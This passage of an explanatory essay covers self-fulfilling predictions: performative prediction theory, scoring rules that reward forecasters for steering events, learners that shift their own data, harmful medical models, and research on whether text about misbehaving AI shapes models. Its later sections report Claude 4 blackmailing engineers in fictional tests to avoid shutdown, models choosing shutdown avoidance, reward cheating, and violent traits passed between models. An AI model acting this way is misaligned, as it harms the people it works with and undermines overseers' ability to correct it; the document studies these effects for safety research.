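Training with planted errors greatly improved social reasoning, including on tests not used in training. On logical questions, only one model improved greatly. But the training did not reliably help models improve over several attempts of their own. Nam and colleagues explain that ignoring someone else's wrong answer only restores what the model could already do, whereas fixing its own wrong answer may require it to solve a problem it has just failed.

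These results support training on the model's own errors, as Wu and colleagues argue, though they did not run reinforcement learning. In the padlock experiment, retraining on the model's own games also removed most of the delusion, and Douglas and colleagues suggest that the usual training of chat assistants may help partly in the same way. But reinforcement learning on single clean questions gives a model little practice with its own failed turns, which may be why the middle column of the table shows so little gain. Engineers should therefore include the model's own failed attempts in the training context and reward the final result. Aviral Kumar and colleagues took a similar approach in 2024, rewarding a model for how much its second attempt improved on its first.

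## Predictions that help to make themselves true

A published forecast can change the event it describes, whereas a language model that names Maxwell as the author of a paper does not change who wrote it. A forecast that changes the event may be right and still do harm, even if the forecaster treats it as an intervention.

Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecast of the probability that a bank will suffer a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. If the forecast is below 0.5, most depositors stay calm and a run happens with probability 0.2. Otherwise they panic, and a run happens with probability 0.95. Forecasts of 0.2 and 0.95 are therefore both correct.

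The forecast of a run scores better than the forecast of calm. A correct forecast of p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the calm outcome and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the run. The expected logarithmic loss is also lower for the run, at 0.20 compared with 0.50. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy will therefore announce the run, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. Neither score includes the depositors' losses from the run.

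Whether a forecasting program learns to announce 0.95 depends on how engineers train it. If they fit it to past outcomes, its forecasts will match the outcomes that its predecessor's forecasts brought about. It will learn to announce 0.2 if its predecessor announced 0.3, and 0.95 if its predecessor announced 0.6. If engineers instead choose among programs by how accurate each one is once people read its forecasts, they will favour 0.95 whichever forecast they start from.

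### When retraining settles down

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of "performative" predictions, which influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a lender that judges a customer risky may charge a high interest rate, which makes the customer more likely to default.

Let θ be a model's parameters, ℓ its loss, and D(θ) the distribution of data that results when people act on that model. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it produces:

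θ_stable = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ_stable)

A model is performatively optimal if its loss on the data it produces is as low as any model can achieve on its own data:

θ_optimal = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

In the bank example, both correct forecasts are stable, but only 0.95 is optimal. "Optimal" here refers only to the prediction loss.

An optimal forecast need not be correct, as a simplified version of Perdomo and colleagues' coin example shows. The forecast probability of heads is 1/2 + θ, and the actual probability is 1/2 + μ + εθ, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. The stable θ is μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal θ is μ/(1 − 2ε). The table uses μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.3.

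| Model | Forecast | Actual probability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before anyone used a forecast | 60.0% | 63.0% | 0.2340 |
| Stable | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.2296 |
| Optimal | 75.0% | 67.5% | 0.2250 |

The optimal model exaggerates. A bolder forecast makes the coin more predictable, and this gain outweighs the error that the exaggeration adds.

Repeated retraining leads to the stable model. The forecasts go from 60% to 63%, then 63.9%, and approach 64.3%. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always converges to a single stable model if

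ε < γ/β

In the theorem, ε is the most the data can shift per unit change in the parameters, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. The theorem assumes unlimited data in each round, and the guarantee for finite samples requires ε to be below half of γ/β.

Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. If an event happens exactly when the forecast puts its probability below 1/2, retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever. Traffic forecasts can have a similar effect when drivers avoid a road forecast to be busy. The bank example also breaks one of these conditions, because a tiny change in the forecast around 0.5 changes the probability of a run by 0.75, so no finite ε describes the public's response. It has two stable forecasts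 instead of one.

Stable and optimal models are close together when predictions influence the data only weakly and the loss is strongly curved. Otherwise, a stable model may be far from optimal. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods for finding stable models converge to the model with the highest loss on the data it produces. Researchers have since proposed many variants of retraining, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey, warns that some may favour models that make the data less varied, which can increase bias.

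### Why honest forecasts do not always score best

Forecasters are normally scored with a proper scoring rule, which gives them the best expected score for announcing what they believe. If q is the forecaster's belief and S(p, q) is the expected score for announcing p, a rule is proper when S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p. Squared error and logarithmic loss both qualify. But the definition holds q fixed while p varies, so it assumes that the announcement does not affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, while most later work left it unstated.

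In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) dropped the assumption that a forecast doesn't affect the event. They let the event's probability be a function f(p) of the forecast p, and call a forecast honest if f(p) = p. They proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with only one honest forecast in which a dishonest one scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how f varies, a forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never both honest and the best-scoring one.

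They also use a bank run as an example, with a smoother response from the public:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The honest forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. The expected squared error is 0.09 for forecasts of 10% and 90%, and 0.24 for 60%. The forecaster scores best, however, by announcing that a run is certain. The run then happens with probability 94.6%, and the expected squared error is only 0.054. This forecast helps to cause the run and also overstates its probability. In the simpler bank example, the best-scoring forecast was honest only because exaggerating beyond 95% had no further effect on depositors.

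The size of the distortion is easy to calculate if the probability of the event rises by a constant α for each unit of the forecast. Under squared error, the best-scoring forecast p then differs from the actual probability by

α(p − 1/2)

If raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the actual probability by one, the forecast can be wrong by up to five points, always in the direction away from 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes and found an average error of 0.10, about equal to moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another.

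For events with two outcomes, they found scoring rules that keep the error below any chosen limit, provided that the forecast's influence is bounded. These rules are impractical when the limit is tight, because the penalty for a given mistake becomes exponentially larger at some probabilities than at others. A program trained with such a rule might predict well near 2/3 and badly near 1/2. The rules also favour either the highest or the lowest honest forecast. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can reduce the error below a minimum that grows with the forecast's influence. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives a simple class of rules that removes the reward for manipulation, but only in a particular model of two-outcome forecasts.

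Changing the training procedure works more generally. If the program treats the outcome probabilities as fixed while it adjusts its forecast, as in repeated retraining, it can settle only on an honest forecast. The forecast it reaches depends on where it starts, not on which honest forecast scores best. The program no longer steers towards a run, but it may still forecast one.

### Learners that change their own inputs

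In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether learning programs exploit their influence on future data when nobody intends them to. In one test, a program predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the right prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict.

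With ordinary training, the program learned the right predictions. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the programs often learned to make the wrong prediction because doing so reduced their later losses.

In another test, an agent plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the reward in the next round by a full point. An agent trained only for immediate reward should always defect, yet population-based training often produced agents that cooperated.

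Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also failed this test in three of five runs without any population. Those agents cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. The agent could not see its previous move, which it usually repeated, so a round in which it cooperated usually followed another cooperative round and brought a higher reward. The agent attributed the benefit of the earlier move to the current one. This resembles the mistake in the box game because the action was a clue to a hidden fact, here the agent's own previous move.

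These results matter to anyone who chooses between forecasting programs by their live record. If an engineer runs several versions, keeps the most accurate, makes small changes to it and repeats, they are doing population-based training by hand. This process can select a program that causes bank runs, even if every version was fitted only to past outcomes.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose readers become more interested in the topics it shows them and return more often if they like the top article. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the readers' interests more and changed the mix of readers faster. The simulation assumes that recommendations affect readers, so it does not measure how large that effect is on real news sites.

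They tried to remove the incentive by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner would benefit from its influence. This method brought the unwanted behaviour close to normal levels in both simple tests but did not work for the recommender. It would also be hard to apply to a bank-run forecast, because only one public reads the forecast and there are no copies to switch between.

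### Accurate medical models that withhold treatment

Hospitals use models' predictions of patients' outcomes to decide whom to treat. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients near the end of life. The hospital trains a model to predict survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds radiotherapy from the patients it would have helped.

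This can look like success, as an invented example shows. Half the patients have fast-growing tumours, and radiotherapy does nothing for the others. The AUC, a common measure of a model's accuracy, is the probability that the model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half.

| | Everyone treated | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
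| Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Six-month survival, all patients | 50% | 40% |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

One patient in ten dies sooner because of the model, while its AUC rises.

Checking calibration, which means comparing predicted probabilities with how often the outcome occurs, would reveal that something had changed. The model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of those patients survived. If the hospital responds by retraining the model on the new data, the model will correctly predict 20%. These patients will still go untreated, and now neither measure will show a problem. In Perdomo and colleagues' terms, the harmful model is now stable.

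van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if the same model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts to use it, then it has either changed no treatment decisions or changed only those that made no difference. A useful model must therefore lose some calibration. They also worked out what a change in AUC means, assuming that the model uses one yes-or-no feature and that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one.

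| Patients treated under the model | Previous practice | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with a good outlook | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Those with a good outlook | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |
| Those at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |

A hospital that introduces a drug for patients its model rates as high-risk should hope that the model's AUC falls, because the drug prevents some of the deaths the model predicted. If the hospital withdrew the model for poor accuracy, patients would lose that benefit.

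These results prove the harm is possible but do not measure how often it occurs. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' simulations, harmful models appeared even without extreme treatment effects, and AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. Doctors do use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, which is the practice that concerns the researchers.

Acting on a misleading prediction can also make it false. Krueger and colleagues cite a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had given them less care because of that prediction, more of them might have died, which would have revealed the model's error.

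### Training on what earlier models wrote

Language models influence later training data when people publish what the models write. If a model wrongly guesses that Maxwell wrote a paper and someone posts the answer online, a later model may learn from it as though an informed person had written it.

Copying also reduces variety, even if no answer has an advantage. Suppose each generation learns how often to name Maxwell from n answers sampled from the previous generation. The proportion p of answers that name Maxwell stays the same on average, but the expected value of p(1 − p), which measures how varied the answers are, shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/n each time. With 100 answers per generation, it falls to about 37% of its original value after 100 generations. Eventually every model either always names Maxwell or never does. Adding fresh human records in each round would prevent this.

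Removing objectionable text from training data may not stop a later model from acquiring an earlier one's behaviour. *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026), a Live Science news report, describes research in which models acquired traits, including a liking for owls and violent tendencies, from data produced by other models. The training data contained no references to violence. This is evidence that traits can spread between models, although it doesn't show that a model's factual predictions become true.

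### Text about badly behaved AI

Training text contains many predictions about AI, from science fiction to safety research, and many of them describe machines that deceive people or seize power. A language model acting as an AI assistant may draw on this text to predict what such an assistant would do. Text written to warn about this behaviour would then help to cause it.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, from scratch. One model received ordinary web text, and another received text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two received ordinary text plus artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total. These documents showed AI systems behaving badly in one model's training text and well in the other's. The models then answered questions in which an AI assistant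 could choose between a safe action and a harmful one, such as avoiding shutdown. There were two sets of questions, and the artificial documents covered the situations in only one of them.

| Harmful choices before chat training | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
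| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Descriptions of good behaviour had a large effect that extended to new situations, while added descriptions of bad behaviour had a small effect that did not. The filtered model is better evidence about the effect of text that people naturally write, and it suggests that this text increases harmful choices. But the filter removed nearly all discussion of AI, so the result does not show that the negative stories are the cause. Each result also comes from one training run.

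Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same chat training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still made harmful choices 34% of the time, while the model that had read about good behaviour did so 9% of the time. The model that had read extra descriptions of bad behaviour also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, which we would not expect if the effect were simply a self-fulfilling prophecy. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to suppress in later training.

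In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about good behaviour, another on the same number about bad behaviour, and a third on neither. All three were then trained in reasoning but not in safety. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. In more realistic conversations, the copies trained on good and bad behaviour mostly scored alike, and both did at least as well as the third. On tasks where the copies acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

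Anthropic found a larger effect in its own Claude models. Claude 4 had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to gaps in safety training, which left the model to fall back on expectations about AI that it had most likely learned from science fiction. Claude misbehaved more often when the test gave the AI character another name. Training on documents about Claude's intended character and stories of well-behaved AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. This is good evidence that such text can help, but weaker evidence that science fiction caused the problem, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause.

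A small number of later examples of behaviour can override what a model has read. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who assign trading ships according to a charter of rules instead of the lowest price. They then trained it on 8,192 decisions in which the charter and the price pointed to the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of those decisions with ones that favoured price over the charter reduced this to 13%. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change.

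AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* accepts the basic idea but doubts that it matters much in practice. The essay discusses an experiment in which fine-tuning on documents made a model more likely to cheat for reward. It objects that fine-tuning makes such documents far more prominent than they would be in ordinary training text, and that even simple later training on behaviour removed most of the effect. Tice and colleagues' results with a filtered model partly answer the first objection, because they concern ordinary text. OpenAI's results support the claim that later training weakens the effect, but Kutasov and colleagues report that their improvements survived reinforcement learning.

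None of these experiments included publishing the resulting model's behaviour and training a successor on what people wrote about it. They show that descriptions of AI can influence a model, but not that the influence grows from one generation to the next.

### Remedies

One way to remove the reward for causing an outcome is to score only forecasts that nobody has read. Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed this in 2017 for AI systems that answer questions. A newspaper could, for example, seal one forecast in 50 at random, publish the other 49, and score the forecaster only on the sealed one. The forecaster would then do best by forecasting how likely a bank run would be if no forecast were published.

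This removes the forecaster's incentive to influence the outcome, but its published forecasts can still do so. If rumours have already raised the risk of a run to 0.55, an honest forecast of 0.55 will cause a panic when the newspaper prints it and raise the risk to 0.95. The method also provides only one score for every 50 forecasts, and it works only if nobody learns what the sealed forecasts contain.

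A randomised trial can measure whether using a model improves outcomes, which the model's accuracy cannot establish. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials in which randomly chosen doctors have access to the model and others do not. In the radiotherapy example, average survival would be 40% with the model and 50% without it, so a trial could reveal the harm even though the AUC rose. A trial that randomised individual patients would need about 385 per group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Randomising doctors requires more patients, because patients who share a doctor tend to have similar outcomes. Comparing survival before and after the hospital adopts the model is cheaper, but other changes in care could account for the difference.

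Such a trial also includes patients whose doctors had no access to the model, so the model did not influence their outcomes. A forecast that reaches everyone, such as one of a bank run, leaves no comparison group.

A model can also predict the outcome of each possible action. For fast-growing tumours in the example, it would predict 40% survival with radiotherapy and 20% without, and for slow-growing ones 60% either way. Doctors could use these predictions to decide whom to treat. But the hospital cannot estimate the 20% from its old records, because it had treated everyone. If doctors had instead chosen whom to treat using information missing from the records, the treatment would again be a clue to the patient's condition. The hospital would need a trial or a well-supported causal assumption.

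A forecaster who predicts the result of each possible action can also have a reason to mislead. Suppose an adviser predicts a project's chance of success under two plans, and the client picks the better one. The adviser can understate the prospects of the plan whose result is harder to predict, and nobody will find out, because the client never tries it. Oesterheld and colleagues point to a remedy by Chen and colleagues, in which the client sometimes chooses at random, so that any prediction might be tested. This works for small decisions but is hard to justify when one choice could ruin a bank or kill a patient.

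Engineers can also record which data a model influenced. A hospital would store each prediction, whether a doctor saw it, and what treatment followed. When the model's accuracy changes, the hospital can compare patients whose doctors saw a prediction with those whose doctors did not. Without a record, engineers have to infer the influence from the data, a problem that *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) studies for continuous streams. A record does not show what would have happened without the prediction, and doctors may have consulted the model mainly for difficult cases, so recording works best when use of the model is also randomised.

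For language models, the equivalent is to record which training documents a model wrote. Given the traits that Hughes describes, knowing where a document came from is safer than checking only its content. But the record misses indirect influence, such as when a person reads a model's answer and repeats it in their own words.
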